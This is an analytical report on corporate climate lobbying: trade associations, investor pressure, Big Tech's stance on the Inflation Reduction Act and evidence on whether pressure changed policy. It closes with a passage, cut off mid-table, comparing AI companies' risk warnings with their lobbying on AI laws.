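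Lobbying ratings improved from 2023 to 2024, as the share of companies that did not meet the criteria fell from 29% to 23%, where it stayed. InfluenceMap attributes the improvement mainly to the companies' trade associations. When an association improves, the ratings of all its members can rise, even those that never asked it to change. The share of companies that fully met the criteria fell from 4% in 2024 to 2% in 2025, so nearly all the companies that left the bottom group moved only to the middle one.

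European companies have improved more. e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds* describes InfluenceMap's study of 200 of Europe's largest companies. The share with aligned lobbying rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2025, while the share with misaligned lobbying fell from 34% to 14%. European companies also publish the most reviews. But they faced stricter climate laws and more committed investors over the same years, and the comparison begins three years before the Standard existed, so it cannot isolate the Standard's effect.

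### Other voluntary frameworks

Companies can also report their lobbying through CDP's annual climate questionnaire. The questionnaire reaches many companies that have never published a review, but companies write their own answers. Hodgson and Rembert found that most named the climate bills they supported and left out those they opposed. Fewer large US companies answered the questionnaire in 2025 than in 2024, according to Governance & Accountability Institute's *G&A Releases 15th Edition of Sustainability Reporting Trends* (2026).

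GRI, an international non-profit, has reporting standards that cover lobbying on any subject, so they are also useful to people interested in tax or labour law. A company using its public policy standard discloses its political contributions and the main issues it lobbies on. The standard has no equivalent of the 1.5°C benchmark, so a company can follow it while lobbying against every climate bill. In November 2022 a UN expert group on net-zero pledges was stricter about conduct, advising companies that make such pledges not to lobby to undermine ambitious climate policy, directly or through associations, though it had no power to make them comply.

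### What investors can enforce, and what needs a law

Investors were meant to enforce the Standard. Jessop (2022) reported at its launch that companies that ignored it risked a shareholder vote. The threat worked quite well at first. Investors filed more than 20 resolutions on Paris-aligned lobbying in the United States and Canada for 2022 meetings, and only four went to a vote. Hodgson and Rembert write that investors withdrew the rest after companies promised progress.

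That threat is much weaker now that support for climate resolutions has collapsed and the SEC has proposed to abolish the rule behind most of them. Investors also have to be careful about acting together. Climate Action 100+ tells its members to make their own voting decisions and gives them no voting recommendations. On 7 October 2026 the SEC published a report on its investigation of some members' conduct during the 2021 contest over ExxonMobil's board (Alsheimer, Fleisher and Ho, 2026, *SEC Report Puts Climate Investor Coalitions On Notice*). Fund managers who read the SEC's report may decide that pressing a company over its lobbying is not worth the legal risk.

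The Standard gives investors a common set of requests and a willing company a procedure to follow. A company that publishes a false account also takes a legal and reputational risk, although it can avoid that risk by publishing nothing. Even with strong investor support, the Standard could not make a company reveal a private meeting or stop an association's campaign.

Mandatory rules can cover such companies. Reports filed under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive include information on lobbying, and InfluenceMap thinks this helps explain why more than a third of European companies disclose their direct climate lobbying well. The EU has since narrowed the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The largest emitters will probably still have to report, but many smaller companies that belong to the same associations will not.

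InfluenceMap concludes that voluntary action is insufficient, and Sullivan and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the Standard, want governments to consider ways of making climate lobbying transparent. The usual objection is the burden on companies. It is also fair to object that if a regulator decided which lobbying is compatible with 1.5°C, the state would be judging its critics' opinions. A disclosure law could avoid this by requiring only facts: which bills and rules a company lobbied on, which side it took, what changes it requested and how much it paid each association. Companies already know these things, so the extra burden should be modest, and investors could apply the 1.5°C benchmark themselves.

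## Big Tech's climate pledges and the Inflation Reduction Act

The five largest American technology companies had much less to lose from climate laws than oil companies, whose main business those laws threatened. But Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta said little in 2022 while associations they belonged to fought the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate spending bill in US history. All five now also build AI models.

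Each company had set a climate target. Apple aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030 across its value chain, which covers its suppliers and customers as well as its own operations, according to edie's *World's biggest tech firms 'dedicate just 4% of lobbying efforts'*. Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emitted. Google's *A climate and clean energy renaissance in the U.S* gives the company's 2030 goals as a net-zero value chain and round-the-clock carbon-free electricity for its data centres and offices. Amazon promised to reach net zero by 2040. In *Facebook Supports Climate and Clean Energy Provisions in the Budget Reconciliation Bill*, Clegg (2021) said that Facebook's own operations had already reached net zero and that it had set a 2030 target for its value chain.

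A company can promise to cut its own emissions without committing to lobby for climate policy. But Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google also joined a campaign supporting the Paris Agreement in June 2017, days after President Trump announced that the United States would leave it (Huddleston, 2017, *Apple, Amazon, and Facebook Join Campaign Supporting Paris Climate Agreement*). Microsoft went further in 2020 and pledged to "use our voice on public policy issues" to help cut emissions worldwide. Silence on climate policy is harder to reconcile with that pledge than with a target for a company's own data centres.

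### From Build Back Better to the Inflation Reduction Act

In 2021 Democrats combined climate measures, social programmes and the taxes to pay for them in one budget bill. They planned to pass it by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. All Republicans opposed the bill, so it needed every Democratic senator's vote.

The bill started at $3.5 trillion. In October 2021 President Biden announced a smaller version, the Build Back Better framework, which cost about $1.75 trillion and included $555 billion for climate. The House passed a version of it, but it died in the Senate. In late July 2022 Senators Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin revived parts of it as the Inflation Reduction Act, with $369 billion for climate and clean energy. The Senate passed the Act 51 to 50 on 7 August, according to the Office of Rep. DelBene's *Senate Amendment to H.R. 5376,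 the Inflation Reduction Act* (2022), and Biden signed it on 16 August.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, fought both bills, mainly over taxes. An early version of the 2021 bill would have raised the corporate tax rate from 21% to 26%. Lobbyists defeated that increase, but a later version still contained about $814 billion in other taxes on corporations, according to Accounting Today's *Key U.S. business lobby likes Biden's climate plan, rejects tax hikes*. The Chamber spent six figures on television ads against the bill in swing districts. Grist reported that the Roundtable called its effort against the tax provisions a "significant, multifaceted campaign".

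The taxes in the 2022 bill were narrower. Companies that report more than $1 billion in annual profit to shareholders would pay at least 15% of it in tax. Many had paid less because of deductions and credits. The bill also taxed share buybacks at 1% and let Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, negotiate drug prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition letter on the Inflation Reduction Act* (2022) objected to these three measures and did not mention the climate provisions.

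Business Roundtable (2022) went further and said that it supported the bill's clean energy incentives, but it opposed the bill for including the minimum tax and not restoring a tax break for research spending. Clark (2022), the Chamber's chief executive, told House members that parts of the bill would help the climate but that these benefits "do not outweigh the negative impacts" of the rest.

### What the five companies said

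Bill Weihl led sustainability at Facebook and worked on clean energy at Google before he founded ClimateVoice, which campaigns among tech workers for stronger corporate lobbying on climate. He wrote in Trellis's *Where was Big Tech on historic climate legislation?* that all five companies endorsed the climate provisions in 2021, "albeit weakly", and that only Microsoft endorsed the 2022 Act before it passed. Weihl is a critic of the companies, but the lists of supporters that others published at the time match his account of 2022. The White House's *Business Leaders and Main Street Business Owners Voice Support Inflation Reduction Act* (2022) named none of the five on 4 August. The next day, *Leading Companies Back $369B Climate Investments* (2022), from the climate think tank C2ES, quoted Microsoft and Shell but none of the other four tech companies.

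The table combines Weihl's account with the companies' statements and press reports of who belonged to each association.

| Company | Chamber member | Roundtable member | On the 2021 bill | On the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | No, had left over climate policy | Yes | Endorsed the climate provisions, by Weihl's account | No endorsement |
| Microsoft | Yes, with an executive on the board | Yes | Backed the climate provisions from 2 October | Encouraged Congress to act on the climate investments, 5 August |
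| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Endorsed the climate provisions, by Weihl's account | Praised the climate provisions after the signing |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Backed the climate investments in early October | No endorsement |
| Meta | Yes | Not named in the reports | Backed the climate provisions in October | No endorsement |

The companies made their 2021 statements while reporters were asking about their memberships. E&E News' *Business titans with climate goals duck reconciliation* noted that Microsoft published its support after the news service contacted it, and did not address its roles in the Chamber and other groups that opposed the bill. Facebook had not yet said anything. According to *Apple and Disney among companies backing groups against US climate Bill*, a Guardian report carried in The Irish Times, none of the companies the Guardian contacted would criticise their associations or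 promise to review their ties to them.

On 26 January 2022 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave "a full-throated endorsement of the climate provisions" at a White House meeting (Shepardson and Alper, 2022, *GM, Microsoft tout Biden climate, social spending push*). The same day, the Roundtable, to which Microsoft's chief executive belonged, issued a statement about the meeting that supported investment in climate programmes but opposed the bill's tax increases. By August Microsoft was more cautious. It praised the Act's climate investments but added, "We're tracking the ongoing legislative process".

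The taxes may explain some of this caution. GeekWire reported that Amazon had paid 10% in tax the year before and less in the two years before that, so the 15% minimum could have cost it a lot. Microsoft had paid more than 15% in all three years, but it had spent $28 billion on buybacks in the previous 12 months, and a 1% tax on that would be about $280 million. Microsoft declined to comment to GeekWire on the taxes, and Amazon did not reply. In 2021 Amazon had said it was willing to pay a higher corporate tax rate, which went further than most Roundtable members did. But a company with large deductions has less to fear from a higher rate than from a minimum tax on the profit it reports to shareholders.

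### How little of the lobbying concerned climate

InfluenceMap's usual score reveals little about companies that stay silent, so the think tank's *Big Tech quiet on climate policy* (2021) instead measures the share of each company's reported federal lobbying on legislation in 2019 and 2020 that concerned climate. The five tech companies averaged 4%, ranging from 2% at Apple to 6% at Facebook, while five large oil companies averaged 38%. In California, climate accounted for an average of 4% of reported lobbying by Apple, Alphabet and Facebook, and 51% of Chevron's.

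When the tech companies did lobby on climate, they concentrated on technical rules that would help them buy renewable electricity. They mostly did not lobby on broader policies such as emissions trading and renewable power targets. InfluenceMap's *Big Tech and Climate Policy* (2021) suggested that the companies' trade associations might be cancelling out this limited lobbying, leaving the companies with a "net zero" influence on climate policy.

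ClimateVoice asked the companies to spend a fifth of their lobbying budgets on climate policy. InfluenceMap later estimated that climate made up 6% of their lobbying activity in the year to June 2021, and that they spent about $65 million on lobbying in 2020. If climate's share of spending was also 6%, it came to about $3.9 million, while a fifth would have been $13 million.

The request also assumes there is a right share, but a net-zero pledge doesn't imply 20%. A company under investigation for monopoly will lobby heavily on competition law however much it cares about the climate. The oil companies' 38% reflects how much climate policy mattered to their business and isn't a standard for responsible companies. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *In what world do we want corporations campaigning?* objected that even 6% was too much, because the institute wants companies to lobby less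 on everything. The percentages are good evidence that climate was a low priority in these companies' lobbying, but what the companies said about a particular bill is better evidence of a gap between their pledges and their lobbying.

### Does opposing the taxes count as opposing climate policy?

Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's chief executive, gave the best case for the associations. He told reporters in late 2021 that many members strongly supported the climate provisions, but that "the things we support are mixed in with the things we oppose". He wanted Democrats to separate the climate spending from the taxes, and thought some of the investments were worth making even if Congress did not fully pay for them. On this view, a company that wants clean energy credits and opposes a minimum tax has no gap between its words and its lobbying, and neither does a member of an association that holds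 both positions. It seems unfair to say otherwise, since legislators could then oblige climate-minded companies to support any tax by attaching it to a climate bill.

The counterargument is that Congress votes on whole bills. Bolten's separate climate bill had little chance of passing, because Republicans opposed the package and had helped keep most climate measures out of the 2021 infrastructure law. Democrats could not pass the Act in 2022 if they lost a single senator, and if the Chamber had defeated it over its taxes, the climate provisions would have failed too.

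The Chamber also pressed legislators to reject the whole Act. Clark's letter warned House members that the Chamber would count their votes in its congressional scorecard. A vote for the Act therefore lowered a member's score. *How the Chamber of Commerce's Scorecard Elevates Climate Deniers*, from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, explains that a score of 70% earns a legislator an award and generally influences the Chamber's election endorsements. Before the Act, the institute had recommended that the Chamber and its members track how the Chamber's positions on other subjects affect the climate.

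Some critics think the taxes were a pretext. David Arkush of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Grist that they were "just a neutral-sounding excuse" and that he suspected the fossil fuel industry was behind the associations' position. ExxonMobil, BP and Chevron were represented in both associations, but many other members had money at stake in the taxes, which is enough to explain the opposition. The Retail Industry Leaders Association welcomed the same tax terms because they kept the main rate low while making more companies contribute. Retailers probably had less to lose from a minimum tax than companies with larger deductions, so its support also suggests that the associations based their positions on their members' tax bills.

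Microsoft later adopted the stricter test itself. Its *Sustainability Policy Alignment* (2024), a review of eight groups, counts an association as aligned on the Act only if it supported both the clean energy provisions and "the overall passage of the bill". The Roundtable and the Chamber failed the second condition. Microsoft's own statement of August 2022 might fail it too, since it encouraged Congress to act on the climate investments but did not clearly ask it to pass the whole bill. Microsoft promised to "redouble efforts to engage" with associations that were not aligned, but it set no deadline and did not threaten to leave. Five of the eight groups exist mainly to promote climate or clean energy policy, so the review was bound to find much agreement.

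These companies came into conflict with their pledges by letting their associations oppose the whole Act without publicly disagreeing. Opposing the taxes did not by itself create that conflict. A company could have said that it disliked the minimum tax but still wanted the bill to pass, and it would have lost little more than some goodwill at the Chamber.

The companies' statements in 2021 make their silence in 2022 harder to defend. Facebook had urged Congress to pass strong climate provisions, including those in the reconciliation bill, but ten months later, when Congress was about to vote on a smaller package, Meta did not endorse it. Google called climate change "the most urgent challenge of our time" only after the Act became law. If Google believed that, it had good reason to object when the Chamber told legislators that a minimum tax mattered more.

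### The repeal and the data centres

Congress reversed much of the Act in July 2025. The new law ended the tax credits for buyers of electric cars, cut short the credits for new wind and solar farms, and restored the research tax break that the Roundtable had wanted in 2022. A company that had objected only to the Act's taxes now had good reason to defend the credits, and could no longer cite the minimum tax as a reason to stay quiet.

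Tech companies also stood to gain from the 2025 law. In March 2025 TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, asked Republican tax writers to keep the 21% corporate rate, restore the research tax break and extend a credit for advanced manufacturing, according to Thomson Reuters' *Tech group lays out tax reform priorities*. Those requests do not show that TechNet opposed the clean energy credits, but a company that wanted the tax breaks might have had a new reason not to attack the bill that contained them. As in 2022, the fair test is whether the company asked under its own name, before the vote, for the clean energy credits to survive.

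The companies also need far more electricity than they did when they made their pledges. Energy demand at data centres more than doubled from 2017 to 2024, growing by 12% a year, according to Trellis' *Climate goals at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft*. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* predicts that emissions from data centres will triple by 2030 and questions whether the five companies' climate strategies are still credible.

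This growth means that electricity policy now affects these companies directly, which gives them a strong commercial reason to lobby on it and weakens the usual excuse for silence. When Weihl launched ClimateVoice, he said most companies stay quiet on issues that matter to society but do not directly affect them, The Express Tribune reported. Lobbying for more electricity is not necessarily climate lobbying, though, because faster permits and new power lines can serve gas plants as well as wind and solar farms. A company in a hurry may accept whichever it can connect first. Whether its energy lobbying matches its climate pledge depends on which kind of power it asks for, and on whether it still supports clean energy policy when gas is quicker.

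## Whether the pressure changed climate policy

Investors, campaigners and researchers spent about a decade trying to close the gap between companies' climate promises and their lobbying. For this pressure to change climate policy, companies had to disclose more of their lobbying and then ask governments for different policies. Their trade associations also had to change what they asked for, and legislators had to pass or keep stricter laws as a result. Evidence for one of these steps is often presented as evidence for another. For example, InfluenceMap's *Our Impact 2015-2025* (2025) counts shareholder resolutions and lobbying reviews in a chapter titled "Real-World Policy Action from Governments".

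### What lobbying did to the Waxman-Markey bill

Pressure on companies over their climate lobbying can change policy only if lobbying affects laws. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tested this in 2019 on the Waxman-Markey bill, a national emissions trading plan that passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. Meng writes in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, roughly 14% of all US lobbying spending in those two years.

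Lobbying reports do not show which companies stood to lose from the bill, so Meng and Rode worked this out from share prices. Gabbatiss (2019) explains the method in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*. At the time, people could bet on whether the bill would pass, and the price of a bet gave a running estimate of the bill's chances. Meng and Rode checked how each company's shares moved when those chances changed. Suppose the bill's chances rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell by 1% as a result. The company would then be worth about 10% less if the bill were certain to pass than if it had no chance.

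The companies that stood to gain or lose the most spent the most on lobbying. The expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, while General Electric was among the big spenders that expected to gain. The expected winners spent more in total, but the expected losers' lobbying had more effect per dollar. Meng and Rode put these results into a model in which companies compete to influence the policy. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports the model's estimate that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

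Earlier research had put the worldwide damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. Multiplying that by the 13 percentage points gives the expected social cost:

0.13 × $467 billion ≈ $60 billion

The calculation depends on the betting price reflecting the bill's real chances, and on share prices responding to the bill rather than to other news at the time. The 13 points also come from a model of how lobbying works, since nobody could observe the same Congress without lobbyists. The $467 billion figure depends on the bill cutting emissions as forecast. After the bill failed, the Obama administration turned to regulation by the EPA, and the value of any cuts this achieved that the bill would also have made should be subtracted from the total.

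Meng also lists other reasons people give for the bill's failure. Democrats lost their filibuster-proof Senate majority after Ted Kennedy died, Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party was rising. These reasons are consistent with the estimate, which is only that lobbying made a close contest harder to win.

The 13 points are the net effect of lobbying on both sides. If the supporters' lobbying helped at all, the opponents' lobbying must have lowered the bill's chances by more than 13 points. So there was plenty to gain from persuading opponents to stop. But the study classed companies by what they stood to lose, and those with the most to lose also had the best reason to ignore a request from their shareholders.

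### More disclosure

The evidence that pressure worked is strongest for disclosure. Few companies seem to have published reviews of their trade associations before investors and campaigners began asking for them. By June 2025, InfluenceMap counted 90 that had done so among the companies targeted by the investor coalition Climate Action 100+. Some companies explicitly cited the pressure. Phillips 66 told investors that its report implemented their resolution, and BP's draft board paper on its review cited the damage InfluenceMap's work was doing to the industry's reputation.

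Companies can also stop disclosing. The coalition's results for October 2025 imply that about 64 of its target companies had a published review. The count of 90 covers every company that has published one since 2018, so unless the two counts used different definitions, some companies published a review and then let it lapse.

### What companies ask for

InfluenceMap's scores are the best available record of whether companies changed what they asked governments for, but it is hard to infer a trend from them. Some of the worst performers' scores hardly changed in the early years. BP got an E+ in an early ranking described in Truthout's *Industrial Firms Are Using Trade Associations to Oppose Climate Policy*, and had the same grade in 2019.

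InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) compared climate targets with lobbying at 293 companies from the Forbes 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. It classed a company as at risk of "net zero greenwash" if the company had announced a net-zero or similar target but had a lobbying grade of C or lower. The grade includes lobbying by the company's associations. By this test, 58% of the companies were at risk. The risk was "significant" for 21.5% of the companies, which had grades between D and F, and "moderate" for 36.5%.

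The 58% is a share of all the companies in the study, including those with no target. About 87% had a target, so the share among those companies is about two-thirds. But the moderate group includes companies with scores of 50 to 65, which InfluenceMap describes as supportive of some climate policies. If "greenwash" means fighting climate policy, the better figure is 21.5% of all companies, or about a quarter of those with targets.

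The researchers also counted the web pages on which each company used net-zero language, and found almost no relationship between that count and the company's lobbying. The correlation was 0.11, so the page count accounted for about 1% of the variation in lobbying scores. This is evidence that the say-do gap was still common eight years after the Paris Agreement. The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether the gap was shrinking.

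The clearest improvement is in Europe, where the share of large companies whose lobbying was at least partly aligned with the 1.5°C limit rose from 27% in 2019 to 52% in 2025, according to InfluenceMap's *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025). Several features of the method affect how much to make of this and similar trends:

- **Old evidence expires.** InfluenceMap gives little weight to anything more than three years old. A company that fought a law in 2019, lost, and has said little since could have a better score by 2024 without having changed its mind.
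- **The benchmark can move.** InfluenceMap judges comments on a specific proposal against what the government first proposed. When governments propose stricter laws, a company that keeps asking for the same thing gets a lower score. The EU's proposals became more ambitious after 2019, so the scores may understate the change in Europe.
- **The sample grows.** The database covered about 600 companies in September 2024 and 1,000 by June 2025. An average over the whole database can therefore change because InfluenceMap added companies in China or India.
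- **Companies learn what scores well.** InfluenceMap's staff had more than 500 contacts with scored companies in 2024 to explain what they would have to do to improve. Some will have changed their lobbying, and others may have learned to word their public letters better.

Even a real improvement would not show that investors caused it. InfluenceMap thinks the European trend probably reflects companies' long-term investment plans. A utility that has already built wind farms has its own reasons to ask for a high carbon price.

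### Targeted and untargeted companies

Researchers measure the effect of investor pressure by comparing companies that investors targeted with similar companies they did not. If climate content grew from 3% to 5% of annual reports in both groups, the pressure had no visible effect, even if the investors were pleased with the reports from the companies they targeted.

*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) applied this method to Climate Action 100+. In 2017 the coalition picked its first 100 companies by taking the largest emitters in one database. Emissions estimates were so uncertain that another database would have produced a very different list. Which large emitters the coalition targeted was therefore partly luck, which makes it fair to compare them with those it left out. The coalition chose another 61 companies at its discretion in 2018, and may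 have picked ones it expected to cooperate.

Hastreiter drew his comparison group from other large emitters in the same industries. The table gives his results for the years to 2022 or 2023.

| Outcome | First 100 companies | 61 companies added by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Climate content of annual reports | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Emissions per unit of output | No clear effect | No clear effect |
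| Targets for 2025 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Targets for 2035 | No clear effect | More ambitious by 0.61 standard deviations |
| Targets for 2050 | More ambitious by 0.42, on weak evidence | More ambitious by 1.16 standard deviations |

The coalition apparently got companies, mainly ones it had hand-picked, to promise more for dates when their current managers will have retired. Its members' combined stake in the target companies grew from an average of 4% in 2017 to 19.5% in 2023, but Hastreiter found no general sign that a larger stake produced more change. He works at the research centre that supplies the coalition with data, so he has no obvious reason to want a negative result.

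The coalition has two good defenses. It did not explicitly ask for emissions cuts until 2023, so those may come later. And if it changed what people expect of every large emitter, the untargeted companies would have improved too, and the comparison would miss the effect. Hastreiter looked for one form of this, in which investors apply what they learn in the coalition to other companies they own, and found no evidence of it.

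Other researchers are more positive. Kevin Chuah of the University of Pennsylvania finds that engagement by groups such as Climate Action 100+ can reduce emissions, particularly in countries with strong climate policy, according to the Investor Group on Climate Change, an investor body that hosted a discussion of his work. Hastreiter objects that Chuah and his co-authors compared the targeted companies with others that may face different obstacles to cutting emissions. If Chuah is right, investor pressure works best where climate policy is already strong, so it would be a poor substitute for that policy.

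*Climate Risk Engagements* (2026) reports that after private talks with one of the world's largest institutional investors, companies were more likely to set science-based targets and disclose climate information, and that their emissions intensity fell modestly. The investor chose which companies to talk to, so selection is a problem here too.

An experiment avoids that problem. A stock index provider wrote to 300 of 1,227 companies, urging them to adopt science-based targets if they wanted to stay in its climate indices. These companies were 33% more likely to commit to a target than the others, according to a summary by Altiorem, an online library of research on sustainable finance. The provider asked for one specific action and stated a penalty for not taking it, which few requests about lobbying have done.

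It is less clear that easier access to the shareholder ballot changes what companies do. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (2026) examined an unexpected change in Securities and Exchange Commission guidance that made it easier for shareholders to bring climate proposals to a vote. Shares in high-emitting companies fell 1.6% after the announcement, but the companies did not cut their emissions or pledge to. The researchers think investors took the change as a sign that stricter environmental policy was coming.

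None of these studies measures lobbying. No published study seems to have compared what targeted and untargeted companies asked governments for, so nobody knows whether investor pressure changed those requests. Researchers could probably study this by comparing letters to regulators from Hastreiter's two groups of companies before and after 2017. Leippold and colleagues published federal lobbying data, but it would be less suitable because they infer a company's side mainly from its executives' political donations, which could stay the same while the company's requests changed.

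Changes in companies' targets may not carry over to their lobbying. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found little evidence that companies made large or immediate cuts in emissions after they adopted net-zero pledges. A company that sets a target for 2050 but does little about it in the near term may not change its lobbying either.

### Two associations that endorsed carbon pricing

Associations have changed more slowly than companies. In Europe, the share of associations that InfluenceMap rates as aligned rose from 2% in 2019 to 12% in 2025, half the gain companies made over the same years. InfluenceMap also says that, worldwide, the number of associations supporting climate action has doubled since 2020 and the number opposing it has fallen by 40%. Doubling from a low base requires few additional associations, and these are InfluenceMap's own scores, published in a report on its own impact.

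The two most important American associations changed their stated positions in early 2021. In January the US Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed a carbon price in 2017, endorsed a "market-based" approach to cutting emissions. That phrase could cover a carbon tax or emissions trading, but it didn't commit the Chamber to either. In March the American Petroleum Institute (API) endorsed an economy-wide carbon price.

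Congress has not voted on an economy-wide carbon price since then, so neither association has had to back one. The nearest test for API was the methane fee in the Inflation Reduction Act, which was a form of carbon pricing because it charged for each ton of a greenhouse gas. API had endorsed carbon pricing in general but opposed this fee, the one federal charge on greenhouse gases that became law. API could argue that the fee duplicated the methane regulation it had come to accept.

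The Act was a less direct test of the Chamber's new position, because it mostly offered subsidies and the Chamber objected to the taxes that paid for them. The Chamber still told House members that it would count a vote for the largest climate bill in US history against them. In both cases, the new position improved the association's public statements but had no visible effect on how it responded to legislation.

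### From an association to a law

The best example of pressure influencing a law is California's Advanced Clean Trucks rule, which requires manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles and which other states can adopt. The Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association campaigned against the rule in eight states. In late 2022 InfluenceMap published an account of the campaign based on documents it obtained under freedom-of-information law, and Ford left the association early the next year. The association and California's air regulator later agreed on a revised target for 2036, and the association ended its opposition in the states. InfluenceMap quotes Sydney Vergis, an official at the regulator, crediting this kind of transparency with supporting the agreement.

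Each step of the chain occurred, though the association got a revised target in return and may have wanted a deal anyway. The agreement did not last. In 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission that California needed to enforce the rule, and four of the manufacturers then sued the state over the agreement.

InfluenceMap reports a similar case in Australia. Its researchers analysed 500 pages of documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests and exposed a campaign by the carmakers' association to weaken a fuel efficiency standard. Tesla and Polestar left the association, Volkswagen left its policy committee, and InfluenceMap says this helped to secure a much more ambitious standard. Electric carmakers gain from such a standard, so Tesla and Polestar had a commercial reason to leave as well as a principled one. Still, the two cases suggest that an effective campaign concerns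 one rule, reveals what the association is telling officials, and comes while governments are still deciding.

### Elections, cheap power and subsidies

Elections explain the American associations' behaviour at least as well as investor pressure does. The Chamber changed its position in January 2021, the month Joe Biden took office, and API followed two months later, when Democrats controlled Congress and new climate laws looked likely. By January 2026, with Republicans in power, API supported repealing the EPA's greenhouse gas finding for vehicles. But investors also had more influence in 2021 than in 2026, so the timing doesn't rule out investor pressure as a cause.

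Solar and wind power also became much cheaper in the 2010s, which gave utilities and large electricity users a reason to support clean energy whatever their shareholders wanted. The lower prices explain little about API, whose members sell oil and gas.

The design of the laws also mattered. Meng and Rode calculated that giving more free permits to companies that expected to lose from Waxman-Markey would have reduced their opposition and improved the bill's chances. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 did something similar by paying companies to build clean energy instead of taxing their emissions. Even API wanted to keep the credits for carbon capture and hydrogen. Much of the support for the Act therefore probably came from its provisions. API, the Chamber and the Business Roundtable still objected to it, and it passed the Senate by a single vote, so the biggest American climate law of the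 period passed without those associations changing their position.

In Europe, climate policy began to weaken while companies' lobbying became more supportive of it. InfluenceMap found that a small number of associations seemed to be influencing policy by arguing that climate rules hurt competitiveness, even as more companies came to support strict rules. This suggests that a few determined associations can influence legislators more than many companies that have moved from opposition to partial support.

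### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

If a decade of pressure had changed what business wanted, companies should have defended climate laws when Republicans set out to repeal them. Republicans weakened those laws in 2025. The tax and spending act of July 2025 could cut new clean power capacity by up to 59% through 2035, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited in Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. Another analysis cited there projects that US emissions in 2030 will be only 3% below current levels, whereas the country's Paris Agreement commitment implied a cut of about 40%. In November 2025, the EPA gave oil and gas companies until January 2027 to comply with methane limits set under Biden.

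This is a harsh test, because the 2024 election might have doomed the laws even if every large company had defended them. The earlier steps in the chain are a fairer test. Among Climate Action 100+ companies, the share with misaligned lobbying did not rise in 2025, so the previous year's improvement lasted at least that long. The number of companies that fully met the criteria fell, but only by three or four. The European scores date from May 2025, too early to show whether companies held their positions through the later fights over EU rules.

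Investor pressure has weakened. Median support for climate lobbying proposals in the United States fell from 64% in 2021 to 28% in 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The large investor studied in *Climate Risk Engagements* held fewer talks with companies about climate after the political backlash, especially in industries where climate matters less to profits. Follow This notes that BlackRock and Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers group.

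The most active opponents remained vocal. Since November 2024, 20 fossil fuel companies and associations have produced 47% of the pro-fossil-fuel messaging that InfluenceMap tracks. Companies' promises have held up much better than the laws. Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* reports that the number of corporate net-zero pledges rose in 2025.

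## What AI companies say about risk and what they lobby for

The remedies for climate lobbying are relevant to AI only if AI companies have a gap between words and lobbying like the one oil companies had. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had such a gap on some measures, most clearly in 2025, when they or their lobbyists sought federal limits on state AI laws without a national safety law to replace them. Anthropic's lobbying has matched its warnings more closely. Meta never warned of as much risk as the others did, so there are fewer warnings that its lobbying could contradict.

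### What the companies have said about severe risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. None of Meta's leaders signed, and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, publicly rejected the fear behind the statement.

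The extinction statement contains no policy proposal, but two of the companies had proposed licensing earlier that month. Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft proposed licences nine days later. These proposals are easier to compare with lobbying than the statement is, because a company that asks for licences has accepted that a government may stop it from releasing a model.

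Meta has since acknowledged some severe risks. In February 2025 it said it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack if it could not reduce the danger. This promise is about Meta's own conduct and, like a company's target for its own emissions, implies little about which laws the company should support.

OpenAI's warnings have become stronger. In September 2026 Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, repeated the chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" and wrote that governments should set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop.

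### Five measures

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

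New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the bill required safety plans and incident reports and prohibited the release of "high-risk models". Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law that December.

The table shows the five companies' positions on these laws and on federal pre-emption. A dash means the company had no clear public position of its own.

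| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbied to narrow it; signed the code | Opposed | Lobbied against the bill; welcomed the law | Says it has supported it | Sought it in March 2025; now supports state laws until Congress acts |
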